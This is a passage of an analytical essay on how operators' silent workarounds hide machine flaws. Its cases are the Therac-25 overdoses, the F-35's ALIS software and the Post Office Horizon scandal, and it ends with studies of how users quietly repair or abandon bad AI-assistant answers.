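The earlier incidents may also have made pilots trust the stall warning less. BEA counted nine cases in which the warning had sounded, usually because turbulence briefly raised the angle of attack while the aircraft's normal protections were off. Some crews descended in response, but many thought the warning didn't fit their situation. In November 2008, Air France told its pilots that earlier crews had not felt the aircraft approach a stall despite the warning. On flight 447 the warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA suggests several reasons, including poor training in stalls and the brief warnings at the start, which the pilots could have taken for false alarms. Nobody knows whether the November note influenced them.

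### The Therac-25 and the key that resumed treatment

Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had learned to clear an alarm dozens of times a day. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) made the machine, and clinics in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses. No authority formally investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner pieced together the standard account, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), from court papers, letters and FDA files.

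When the machine detected a serious fault, it suspended treatment and required a complete reset. For faults its designers considered minor, it only paused, and the operator could press the "P" key, for "proceed", up to five times before a reset was required. *The Operator Interface*, a companion text to Leveson and Turner's article, says a radiation therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

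The screen often identified a fault only by the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that "it was not out of the ordinary for something to stop the machine". Her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she believed an overdose was virtually impossible.

#### What "Malfunction 54" meant

On 21 March 1986, a man came to a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, for his ninth treatment after the removal of a tumour from his back. He had been prescribed electrons. The operator, who was experienced and typed quickly, entered "x" for X-rays out of habit, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e". When she started the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54".

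A sheet attached to the machine translated the error message as "dose input 2". An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, which suggested the harmless possibility, an underdose. The machine had also classed the fault as a pause. The operator pressed "P", as she normally did, and the machine stopped again with the same message and the same apparent underdose.

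Later simulations put the patient's dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, around 90 to 140 times the 180 rads his doctors had prescribed. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the operator pressed "P" and the beam hit him again. She could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He died five months later from complications of the overdose.

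Leveson (1995) explains in *Safeware* that the machine produced X-rays with an electron current about 100 times stronger than the one for electron treatment, and that it placed a metal target and a filter between the beam and the patient. If an operator corrected "x" to "e" quickly enough, one part of the program moved the equipment for electrons into position, but another part kept the beam settings for X-rays. The patient then received the stronger beam without the target or filter. The beam overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so they gave a low reading and the display was misleading.

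Pressing "P" restarted the treatment with the existing settings. This was sensible after an ordinary underdose, since the patient still needed the rest of the radiation, but after this fault it made the machine fire the wrong beam again.

An operator could hardly have learned the difference from experience. Suppose a clinic has ten pauses a day, 250 days a year, and one pause a year conceals an overdose. Pressing "P" is then harmless 2,499 times out of 2,500. An operator who spent three minutes checking the patient after every pause would spend 125 hours a year on checks and find one overdose. Her many successful restarts are good evidence about the usual causes of a pause, but not about a cause she has not met.

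#### How AECL interpreted the machine's record

AECL had even less excuse for relying on past success. Its March 1983 safety analysis left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it on machines in the field, had reduced them. A quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours. According to *Therac-25 software development and design*, another companion to the article, he explained when questioned that he meant 2,700 hours of use, which counted time spent treating patients without an obvious accident as testing.

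AECL also dismissed new accidents by saying it knew of no earlier ones. In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to the company about a patient with unusual striped burns. AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had suffered an overdose the previous year. After the accident in Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, failed to reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. The hospital physicist says they also told him they knew of no overdoses.

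The centre put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, and "Malfunction 54" appeared again. This time the intercom was working and she heard him moan. He died three weeks after the treatment.

The physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly. Hager had to practise before he could produce it at will, and an AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. Tests by slow typists had therefore given little information about how the machine would behave with an experienced operator. Practice had increased *p* in the formula, the share of uses in which the flaw appeared.

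### What the cases share and where they differ

In all three cases, the people judging the risk gave too much weight to a good outcome and too little to how it had come about. Lion Air's engineers did not know that the captain had switched off the trim. Airbus and EASA did not examine whether crews had used the procedure that the safety classification depended on. AECL counted hours of use as software testing, although nobody had been checking the software during those hours.

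But the information was lost in different places. On the flight to Jakarta, one captain knew the most important facts and left them out of the log, so better reporting could have helped within hours. Air France and Airbus already had many reports and some of the flight data, but they needed to ask a further question about the recoveries they knew of. More reports of the same kind might not have prompted it. At Tyler, the operator could not have reported an overdose when she pressed "P", because both the display and her experience suggested an underdose.

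The Lion Air captain and the earlier Airbus crews recovered from the same faults that later contributed to the crashes. Therac-25 operators, by contrast, mostly restarted the machine after low dose rates and other nuisances unrelated to the programming error that killed the patients in Tyler. Even a complete record of those restarts would not have measured the danger from that error, but it could have shown AECL how thoroughly using the machine had accustomed operators to ignoring a message that might mean an overdose.

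### Is this only hindsight?

Investigators decide which earlier incidents matter after they know which machine crashed. Operators recover from faults every day, and most of those faults never kill anyone. The French aviation authority received about 7,000 safety reports a year from Air France alone. At that rate, it would have received some 6,400 during the eleven months in which the airline's crews filed nine reports of lost speed readings, or roughly 700 for each of those nine. An investigator could find apparent warnings of almost any accident among that many reports.

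This objection is right that three cases chosen because people died cannot show how often recoveries are followed by a disaster. To estimate that, researchers would have to collect a large number of recovered faults before anyone knew what would follow, then count how many later caused serious harm. None of the three investigations did this, so they don't show that a run of recoveries usually ends in a catastrophe, or that a safe landing is a bad sign.

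The objection is weaker as a defence of the decisions, because some people recognised the problem in advance. Air Caraïbes replaced its probes after two incidents, and two Air France captains described how the failure could unsettle a crew. The staff in Yakima asked AECL about a possible overdose weeks before the first accident in Tyler. None of them knew what would happen next. They may look wiser than they were, because people forget warnings that came to nothing, but their concerns were specific and someone could have checked them.

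Some of the evidence would have been worrying even without a later accident. If flight 447 had reached Paris, its designers would still have had 13 incidents in which crews apparently did not use the procedure. If Lion Air had found the bad sensor overnight, a stall warning that lasted a whole flight should still have been logged. A code that could mean either too much radiation or too little was poor design even before it misled anyone.

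Regulators can act on incidents that crews survive, without waiting for a crash. In August 2001, the French aviation authority ordered airlines to replace an earlier type of probe on the A330 after several had reported lost or fluctuating speed readings. The result was mixed, because one of the two permitted replacements was the model that later iced up on flight 447.

The Therac-20, an older machine, shared some software with the Therac-25 and had the same programming error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class arrived, then gave no trouble for months. This had happened ever since the centre acquired the machine. After the Tyler accidents, the physicist Frank Borger traced the blown fuses to the unusual ways beginners edited their entries, and then to the error. The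 error never injured a patient on the Therac-20 because separate protective circuits kept the beam off. The blown fuses were still a sign of the danger the software could pose in a machine without those circuits.

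## How a workaround becomes permanent and delays the redesign

A designer can know about a flaw, read the record correctly and still leave the machine unchanged because a redesign costs money. Whether the redesign seems worth the money depends on who has to deal with the flaw in the meantime. Workarounds shift much of that burden to operators, and the case for a redesign can weaken the longer they bear it.

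### A worthwhile redesign that nobody approves

Let *C* be the cost of a redesign that removes the flaw and *T* the number of years the machine will stay in use. Each year the flaw costs the designer an amount *D*, in repairs, refunds and lost sales. It also costs the operators an amount *O*, in time, stress or money. A designer who looks only at its own books will approve the redesign if

*D* × *T* > *C*

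For designer and operators together, the redesign is worthwhile if

(*D* + *O*) × *T* > *C*

Suppose 2,000 of the ovens with the hot corner are in use and will last another ten years. Moving the heating element in all of them would cost $1.5 million. Each baker spends three minutes a day turning trays. Over a year of 300 working days, that adds up to 15 hours, worth $300 at $20 an hour. Together the bakers lose $600,000 a year. The manufacturer loses $50,000 a year on service visits and on customers who buy another brand.

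The flaw will cost the manufacturer $500,000 over ten years, a third of the price of the redesign, so the manufacturer refuses to redesign the machine. The total cost to everyone is $6.5 million, more than four times the price of the redesign.

Before the bakers learned to turn the trays, burnt bread and angry phone calls might have cost the manufacturer $400,000 a year, and at that cost it would have approved the redesign. The workaround probably saved the bakers money too, but the manufacturer no longer paid most of the cost that remained.

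After enough delay, refusing to redesign the machine becomes the correct decision. With only two years of use left, the flaw will cost everyone a total of $1.3 million, which is less than the redesign would cost. A manufacturer that reviews the question once a year and refuses each time for the same reason will be wrong in the first eight reviews and right in the last two.

The bakers could pay for the redesign themselves, since each would save $3,000 over ten years and an equal share of the redesign is only $750. That works if the manufacturer knows how much turning the trays costs its customers, and if the customers still think of it as a cost. It also helps if they can threaten to buy elsewhere. Hospitals pay for the half-hour or so that nurses lose to failures each shift, but they pay for it through ordinary wages, and no supplier is billed for it.

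### The F-35's logistics software

The American F-35 fighter depends on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), a collection of more than 65 programs for maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, developed ALIS for the Pentagon. Auditors for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) visited five of the ten American F-35 bases and heard from more than 160 people who used the system.

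Many F-35 parts have electronic records that include their remaining service life. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly, even when maintainers know that the part is sound. At one base, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered in June 2018 came without a record. People at another base reported up to 400 record problems a week.

A squadron could ask the contractor to fix a record, but the answer sometimes took months. People at one base said the Pentagon also paid a fee for each request. Commanders therefore often let aircraft fly despite the warning. At all five bases, staff also kept their own records outside ALIS because they did not always trust its data. Some worried that they would overlook something in a spreadsheet, or that after ignoring so many false alerts they would ignore a real one.

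One base estimated that it spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year on manual tracking. In an earlier GAO review, which Maurer (2019) summarised for Congress in *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment*, one Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and manual workarounds because ALIS did not work as needed. That is the working time of about 22 people. Neither estimate represents the whole fleet.

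Another base had 20 people working full time as unofficial "ALIS Expeditors", who tracked problems and pressed the contractor to solve them. The Air Force was already paying their wages, so their work added nothing to the recorded cost of ALIS.

#### What the Pentagon measured

In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon set performance targets for ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, based on what its users needed. The Pentagon agreed, but by 2020 it still had no targets and did not know how ALIS affected the fleet's readiness. Testers checked only whether each new version was better than the last.

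Two bases had begun keeping their own count of the hours that ALIS problems grounded aircraft. One recorded 16,221 hours in a year, or 2% of possible flying time, and the other recorded 0.5%. Neither base counted aircraft that flew because someone had found a workaround or a commander had overruled the system. Elsewhere, staff recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems, much as hospitals recorded pump faults as user error.

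Workarounds also affected how urgent a flaw looked. The program sorted ALIS deficiencies into five categories, and the third was for flaws that harmed an essential capability but had a known workaround. A flaw could therefore rank below the two most serious categories because users had found a way around it. In September 2019, about 4,700 deficiencies were open, and about a third dated from 2017 or earlier.

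The system's training records were so troublesome that in January 2018 an Air Force command officially allowed some squadrons to use an older program instead. Program officials later suggested that this feature, and others that people did not use consistently, might not be required. But people at the bases had told GAO that they avoided it because it did not work properly. Officials could not tell from low usage alone whether a feature was useless or was useful but badly made.

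GAO found that the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin had mostly fixed problems case by case instead of paying for deeper changes to the design. The Pentagon told the auditors that it did not consider ALIS a major driver of the F-35's cost. It had estimated the system's lifetime cost at about $17 billion, roughly 1% of the program's $1.6 trillion. That comparison omits the squadrons' unrecorded hours, and the program office could not say how much it had spent on ALIS so far.

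#### Was it wrong to wait?

The Pentagon may still have been right to spend money on other things first. In 2018, F-35s were unable to fly about 30% of the time for lack of parts, according to Maurer, far more than the 2% and 0.5% that two bases attributed to ALIS. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could fly and perform at least one mission fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in 2025. The program office mainly blamed a shortage of parts, slow repairs, inefficient maintenance and corrosion. But missing records may have caused some of the delays attributed to missing parts, and before 2020 nobody had collected the figures needed to tell how many.

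By early 2020, the Pentagon had decided to replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). Smaller and faster hardware reached squadrons first. The program had expected to start delivering the new software in 2022, Inside Defense reported, but Defense Daily's *Start of F-35 ODIN Software Fielding to Squadrons Delayed Until 2025* reports a further delay.

DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the Pentagon operational test office's review of fiscal year 2024, describes the later plan. The program would repackage the ALIS software a little at a time instead of moving it all to the new hardware at once. It planned the first release for the summer of 2025 and the third for the summer of 2026. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that included work on the changeover, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics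 and mission planning software for F-35* (2026). Two months later, more than eleven years after GAO first asked for targets, the Pentagon gave GAO documents showing that it had performance targets for ODIN and a process for measuring ODIN's effect on the fleet.

When an F-35's mission systems become unstable in flight, the pilot may have to work around the problem by resetting them. ALIS cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots rarely enter them by hand because the process is cumbersome. DOT&E says that the official reliability figures therefore miss the instability, and that only the contractor's engineers can trace it, with proprietary tools. DOT&E wants ODIN to record the resets.

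### The Post Office's Horizon system

While the F-35's flaw took up its maintainers' time, a flaw in the software used by British post offices cost branch managers money, and some went to prison. Most branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people who run them under contract to the state-owned Post Office. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system from the Japanese company Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a manager counted less than that, the difference was a shortfall.

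In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), on a claim by 555 subpostmasters, Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls on many occasions. He found the first version, in use until about 2010, "not remotely robust", and the second only slightly better. The version introduced in 2017 was far more reliable.

#### How paying hid the fault

Suppose a branch correctly has £10,000 in cash, but a bug makes Horizon show that it should have £12,000. The manager has to settle the difference before starting the next accounting period, so she puts in £2,000 of her own. The cash now matches Horizon's figure, and an auditor who arrives the next morning will see no sign of the bug or the manager's loss.

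A manager who couldn't pay the £2,000 could accept it as a debt to the Post Office. Some managers falsely declared that they had the missing cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Paying, accepting the debt and making a false declaration all let the branch open for business and removed the discrepancy from the current accounts.

This makes *D* negative in the cost comparison, because the false shortfall had cost the Post Office nothing, and it or one of its clients ended up with £2,000 of the manager's money. The Post Office decided whether to pay for a repair of Horizon, and the better managers were at finding the cash, the less a repair could save it.

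Many managers complained by telephoning a helpline, because at the end of an accounting period the screen let them settle a shortfall but not dispute it. Alan Bates, who later led the court case, refused to accept liability for an unexplained shortfall, and the Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Another claimant, Mrs Stubbs, said the Post Office had promised a full investigation to the member of Parliament who intervened for her. An earlier judgment in the case, the High Court of Justice's *Post Office Group Litigation*, found that the "investigation" apparently consisted of Fujitsu's assertion that nothing was wrong with the equipment.

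The managers' payments were therefore much less voluntary than a nurse's decision to type in a number. The contract made managers responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office demanded payment without first establishing the cause. It also prosecuted managers. Around 1,000 were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Those convictions gave other managers a strong reason to pay quietly, and may also have made Horizon look more reliable, because each one officially recorded a software error as theft or false accounting.

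#### How remote corrections hid it

Fujitsu's support staff had a different way to balance a branch's accounts. Richard Roll, who worked there in the early 2000s, told the court that engineers could change a branch's data from their own office. Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions without the manager's knowledge. In the first version of Horizon, an inserted transaction could look as if someone at the branch had entered it. The Post Office had denied for years that such access was possible.

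Suppose an engineer notices the false £2,000 and enters a transaction that cancels it. The manager never sees a shortfall and has nothing to complain about. The accounts look correct, but the bug is still in the program and may affect another branch next week. If the engineer gets the correction wrong, the manager faces a shortfall that nobody at the branch can explain, and the record may make it look as if she caused it.

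One bug, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, could stop one counter from receiving what another had recorded, so staff might enter a transfer twice. Restarting the computer usually got the branch working again. In an early 2006 email that the court later saw, a Fujitsu engineer wrote that the problem had been around for years and affected several branches most weeks.

The first bug listed in the High Court of Justice's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, is the receipts and payments mismatch, which affected the second version of Horizon. It could remove a shortfall or surplus from a branch's own figures but not from the central records, so the manager believed that the accounts had balanced. A note of a 2010 meeting between Post Office and Fujitsu staff listed the risks if the bug became widely known. Branches might lose confidence in Horizon,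 and the news might affect legal cases in which managers disputed the system's figures.

An expert for the Post Office used Fujitsu's records of known errors to estimate that bugs could explain only a small part of the managers' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation. Such records are bound to miss many of the errors that managers paid for without persuading anyone to investigate.

#### When the cost reached the books

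Horizon's supplier had compared repair with redesign almost at the start. Engineers had recommended rewriting the part of the program that handled counter transactions because it was unstable. According to a document of May 2000 that emerged at the public inquiry, managers at Fujitsu's British subsidiary chose to keep paying for maintenance instead. They compared only the company's own costs and did not count the branch managers' savings.

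The Post Office and the government did not bear most of the remaining cost until two decades later. In the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*, published in late 2025, its chair said that 9,100 victims had received more than £1.2 billion in total. Taxpayers have funded much of it. Including that sum in *D* in 2000 would have made even a very expensive rewrite look cheap.

The harm went beyond money. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) records that the first volume of the inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, called the effect on the managers "disastrous". The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, saw a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He was also satisfied that Post Office employees, some of them senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make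 errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*.

The first volume dealt mainly with the victims and their compensation. The rest of the report was still outstanding in July 2026, when Williams (2026) published *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*. The technical findings here therefore rest mostly on the 2019 judgment. That judgment is strong evidence that the bugs and the remote access existed, but it did not settle how much of each manager's loss came from a bug.

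### When a repair would break people's work

Operators can also raise the cost of a redesign, *C*, by coming to rely on the flaw. The baker in the first example puts her wettest dough in the hot corner. If the manufacturer fixes the corner, that dough will come out underbaked until she changes her routine. If each of the 2,000 bakeries spoils $200 worth of bread while relearning, the total cost of the redesign rises from $1.5 million to $1.9 million, and it takes almost three more years of use to pay for itself.

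Software engineers call this Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a program has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, including its mistakes, whatever its designers promised.

Microsoft Excel has kept one such mistake for about forty years. It stores dates as numbers, starting with 1 for 1 January 1900, but wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, so the number for every date from 1 March 1900 onward is one too high. Microsoft copied the error from Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet of the 1980s, so that people could move their work to Excel.

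Excel wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, an error carried over from Lotus 1-2-3. Microsoft explains on its support page that correcting the error would shift almost every date in existing worksheets, disrupt formulas and cause trouble with other programs that use the same date numbers. A cell containing 61, for example, would change from 1 March 1900 to 2 March. Leaving the error in place gives the wrong day of the week for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people need. An engineer could have fixed the first version of Lotus 1-2-3 in minutes, but once millions of people had saved their work in these numbers, the fix would have done more damage than the bug.

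ALIS has a milder version of the same problem. People at one base told GAO that staff had each developed their own way of operating the system because they lacked good training. A replacement that suits one squadron's habits may disrupt another's, and the designers have to learn what those habits are before they can allow for them.

### When it is reasonable to leave a workaround in place

Excel's calendar error is a flaw worth keeping, because Microsoft knows exactly when it appears and has published its consequences, which are small. A replacement can also be worse than the original machine. DOT&E has repeatedly warned of the high risk of giving squadrons an immature and poorly tested successor to ALIS, so even someone who counted all the wasted hours might have kept the old system for a while.

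To make this decision well, a designer needs to know how often the flaw appears, what each workaround costs, how often workarounds fail and what happens when they do. Suppose a machine has a fault 100 times a year, and operators take five minutes to work around it each time, at a total cost of about $250 a year. One workaround a year fails and spoils $500 worth of material. Over ten years the flaw will cost $7,500, so it isn't worth spending $50,000 to remove it.

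If the one failure could kill a patient or crash an aircraft, it would justify spending far more, even if the fault rate and the operators' skill stayed the same. But a designer who hears only about that failure will leave the other 99 faults out of the calculation.

The designer also needs to know who has to make up for a machine's flaws. Asking bakers to turn their trays may be fair if the manufacturer tells them before they buy and lowers the price. The Post Office had no comparable excuse, because it made the managers pay for an unknown number of errors while assuring them and the courts that the system was reliable.

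Conditions change, so a decision to tolerate a flaw needs a review date and a way to notice when the workaround has become more of a burden. The workaround itself can make that review harder. When submarine captains switched off the magnetic exploder, nobody could tell whether the improved versions worked. For ALIS, a record of the hours spent on manual tracking would have been enough to start with. The program office would have had a reason to keep that record if it had also had to pay for those hours from its own budget.

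## How users of AI assistants repair or abandon bad answers in silence

The F-35 program office never counted the hours its users spent on workarounds. The developer of an AI assistant starts with more information, because users often cope with bad answers in conversations that pass through the developer's servers. But those conversations contain only what the users typed, and users seldom mention whether an answer was good.

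Suppose the baker asks an assistant to scale a recipe from 12 loaves to 30. The assistant multiplies the flour, water and yeast by 2.5 but leaves the salt unchanged. If she notices, she has several ways to get on with her morning:

| What the baker does | What the developer can see |
|---|---|
| Rewords the request | A second, similar request, which could also be a change of mind |
| Asks for another try | Two answers to one request, with no reason given |
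| Corrects the salt by hand | A conversation that ends after the answer |
| Starts a new chat | Two conversations, the first apparently finished |
| Switches to another company's assistant | A conversation that ends after the answer |
| Gives up | A conversation that ends after the answer |

In the last four rows, the original conversation ends just as it would if the answer had been right. (With an AI agent, she could also write a standing instruction about salt.)

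Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people who described doing most of these things. Participants commonly started by repeating or rewording the request. Some tried different companies' models until one worked. One participant accepted inferior answers and repaired them by hand, explaining that "it's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting".

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant. To protect privacy, an AI model classified the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, including the user's own vague requests, in 49.7% of conversations. The user actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those, or 39% of all conversations.

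Users most often responded to friction by correcting the assistant or supplying what was missing (49.7% of conversations with friction), followed by rewording or repeating the request (22.3%). They started again within the same chat in only 0.8% of them. The method could not detect people who opened a new chat, left the site or edited the answer afterwards, so it mostly covers the behaviours at the top of the table.

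In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 10,536 messages donated by 36 undergraduates. Students who often revised their prompts, expressed frustration or asked for clarification were more likely to stop using ChatGPT.

Such departures can make an assistant look better. Suppose 100 people each ask ten questions a week. The assistant fails 20 of them half the time and the other 80 only 5% of the time, so the overall failure rate is 14%. If those 20 people leave, the rate falls to 5%, although the assistant has not changed.

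### Counting the failures that users let pass

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how many bad answers pass without comment. They used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats. They excluded immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit chats, then drew 100,000 English conversations at random.

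AI models labelled the conversations, since judging a single one could mean debugging code or researching an obscure subject. The main labeller, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a failure in 62,557 of them. In 49,368 of these (79%), the failure was invisible, meaning the user gave no overt sign of it. In 7,632 (12%), it was visible because the user complained, corrected the assistant or restated the request. The remaining 5,557 (9%) were mixed, meaning the user reacted to some failures but not others.

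Potts and Sudhof conclude that a developer who looks only for overt signs of trouble would catch 12% of failures. That is slightly too pessimistic, because the mixed conversations also contain overt signs. The developer could notice trouble in 21% of the failed conversations, but would miss part of it in the mixed ones.

The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before the problem is solved. The next most common were answers that plausibly addressed a different goal from the user's, and wrong answers that the assistant gave with complete confidence and the user accepted.

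#### How the models labelled the conversations

At first, Potts and Sudhof had two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, read each conversation and label it directly, but the two disagreed too often. They then split the work into two stages. First, models checked each turn of a conversation for 63 signals, 50 about the assistant, such as a factual error, and 13 about the user, such as a repeated request. Then the labeller read only a short report of those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of which kind.

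Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two labellers, is 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. On 10,000 test conversations, kappa rose from 0.62 with direct reading to 0.84 with the two stages.

They also report 94% agreement between the two models, but this is an average over four yes-or-no questions, one for each label (invisible failure, visible failure, mixed, or no failure). If one model chose "visible" and the other "mixed", they still agreed that the other two labels didn't apply, which counted as 50% agreement. The models therefore gave the same label to about 88% of conversations.

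Some of the improvement was to be expected, because in the second stage both models read the same report and would tend to agree even where it was wrong. They agreed much less on the signals themselves, with a kappa of 0.49 for whether the assistant had made a factual error and 0.20 for whether it had silently assumed something about the request. These scores compare the models only with each other, so they cannot show how often a careful human reader would have agreed.

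#### Short conversations and old models

In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user sent only one message. A user who never replies to an answer cannot show displeasure with it, so a failure in such a conversation counts as invisible whatever the user thought. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%.

Nearly all of the 13,189 visible and mixed failures must come from longer conversations, where they make up half of the failures. The other half are invisible, so longer conversations account for roughly 13,000 of the invisible failures, and conversations with a single request account for the remaining 36,000 or so.

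The conversations also date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on much weaker models. To see how newer ones would do, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 single requests from the collection and had four models answer them again: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, and the newer models failed in under 10%. (The estimate of 36,000 implies a failure rate of about 57% for single requests, so it may be too high.)

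Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this follows from the design, since no user read the new answers or could object to them. The drop in failures is more informative, although Claude Opus 4.6 judged its own answers as well as those of the other models.

### How much of the silence is compensation

A baker compensates for a flaw when she notices the missing salt and adds it herself, but not when she fails to notice and bakes 30 bland loaves. She wasn't compensating for the oven's faulty thermometer either. Potts and Sudhof count both salt cases as invisible failures because their definition covers any user who "did not catch it or react to it".

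Their study therefore cannot show what share of failures users noticed and quietly dealt with. Among the invisible failures, that share could be anywhere from almost none to almost all, so quoting the 79% as a measure of hidden workarounds would be a mistake.

The definition also leaves out many of the workarounds people use within a chat. Restating the request counts as a visible reaction, so if the baker rewords her question and gets the right amount of salt, her conversation should be among the 12%. The study groups her with the people who complained, even though she worked around the flaw without reporting it.

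A chatbot user can get a better answer by complaining to the chatbot, whereas a nurse who complains about a scanner still has to find another way to give the medicine. The user's complaint can therefore be both a workaround and a description of the fault. That may be why visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where, as Potts and Sudhof suggest, many users are experts who can spot a mistake and are inclined to object. Unlike skilled nurses, who tended to make flaws harder to see, skilled programmers may expose them if they stay in the chat and somebody reads it.

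Asking users for their reactions at the time gives better evidence of what they notice. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people chatted with one of 20 AI models about tasks of their own choosing and privately noted their reactions. One participant, an inexperienced traveller, asked for help preparing for a trip to a conference and received a standard checklist. In a private note, the participant complained that the checklist was generic and ignored the conference. The participant then asked the model for a structured breakdown without mentioning these complaints.

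That participant noticed the flaw and coped with it, but a developer reading the chat would see an ordinary follow-up request. Jin and colleagues classed only 2.9% of user messages as new attempts at an earlier request and 57% as extensions of one, and they suggest that users rarely need to retry. The traveller's case is a reason to treat that suggestion with caution, since a user who seems to be extending a task may be repairing an answer. One example cannot show how often this happens, but a researcher could estimate it by comparing all the private notes with the messages that followed.

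### Why users explain so little

Sharma and colleagues wanted to know why people give AI assistants so little useful feedback when they readily give it to each other. They cite an earlier analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Fewer than 4% of those conversations contained any feedback, and much of it was as brief as "wrong". Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom used assistants for complex work such as coding and research. The other five, including school teachers and retired people, mostly asked simpler questions.

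The interviews pointed to four barriers:

- The assistant loses track of the goal, so the user has to keep explaining it or start again.
- Checking whether an answer is true, or whether a correction has worked, takes effort.
- Users know that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Users give too little detail for the assistant to act on, often because retyping the request is easier.

Four of the five less experienced users had not known that they could give feedback. One of the others stopped giving it if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice.

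The earlier inequality about reporting applies here, because correcting an answer takes time and may not work. Fear of blame, which discouraged nurses from reporting, is not among the four barriers. Users stay silent even when criticising the machine carries no obvious risk, so a developer cannot assume that users with nothing to fear will report flaws.

#### What better tools changed

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a version of the ChatGPT interface with extra tools. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, undo a step, compare two answers side by side or ask the assistant to explain how it had interpreted their instructions. If they couldn't say what was wrong, they could open a panel in which the model asked them questions about it.

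Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, spending at least 20 minutes on each. With FeedbackGPT, 58% of their feedback referred to the goal of the task, compared with 32% with ChatGPT, and 91% specified what to change, compared with 66%. The average feedback message was also longer with FeedbackGPT, at 585 characters compared with 242, though some of the extra length may be highlighted text that the tool inserted.

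The feedback did not become significantly clearer, and participants did not rate their productivity or the finished text significantly higher. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback fell on them. All were familiar with AI assistants, and Sharma and colleagues recruited them through technology companies and universities, so the results may not apply to people who don't know they can give feedback.

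Sharma and colleagues use "feedback" for anything a user tells the assistant to improve its next answer. A precise comment on one paragraph is still a first-order fix if it stays in that chat. It helps the designer only if someone at the company collects such comments and looks for a common cause. Sharma and colleagues suggest using the comments to train later models but did not test this.

### What a follow-up message reveals

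A developer could try to infer dissatisfaction from what users type next. The monitoring system in *TRACE* (2026) treats rewording, repetition and an abrupt change of subject as signs of an unhappy user. It also counts suddenly ending a session as an explicit sign, like a thumbs-down, although a user who got a good answer may leave just as suddenly.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how much follow-up messages reveal about users' dissatisfaction. They took 107 English conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the answers that dissatisfied them, and had a range of models try to identify the messages that came straight after those answers. These made up 17.8% of the 824 user messages.

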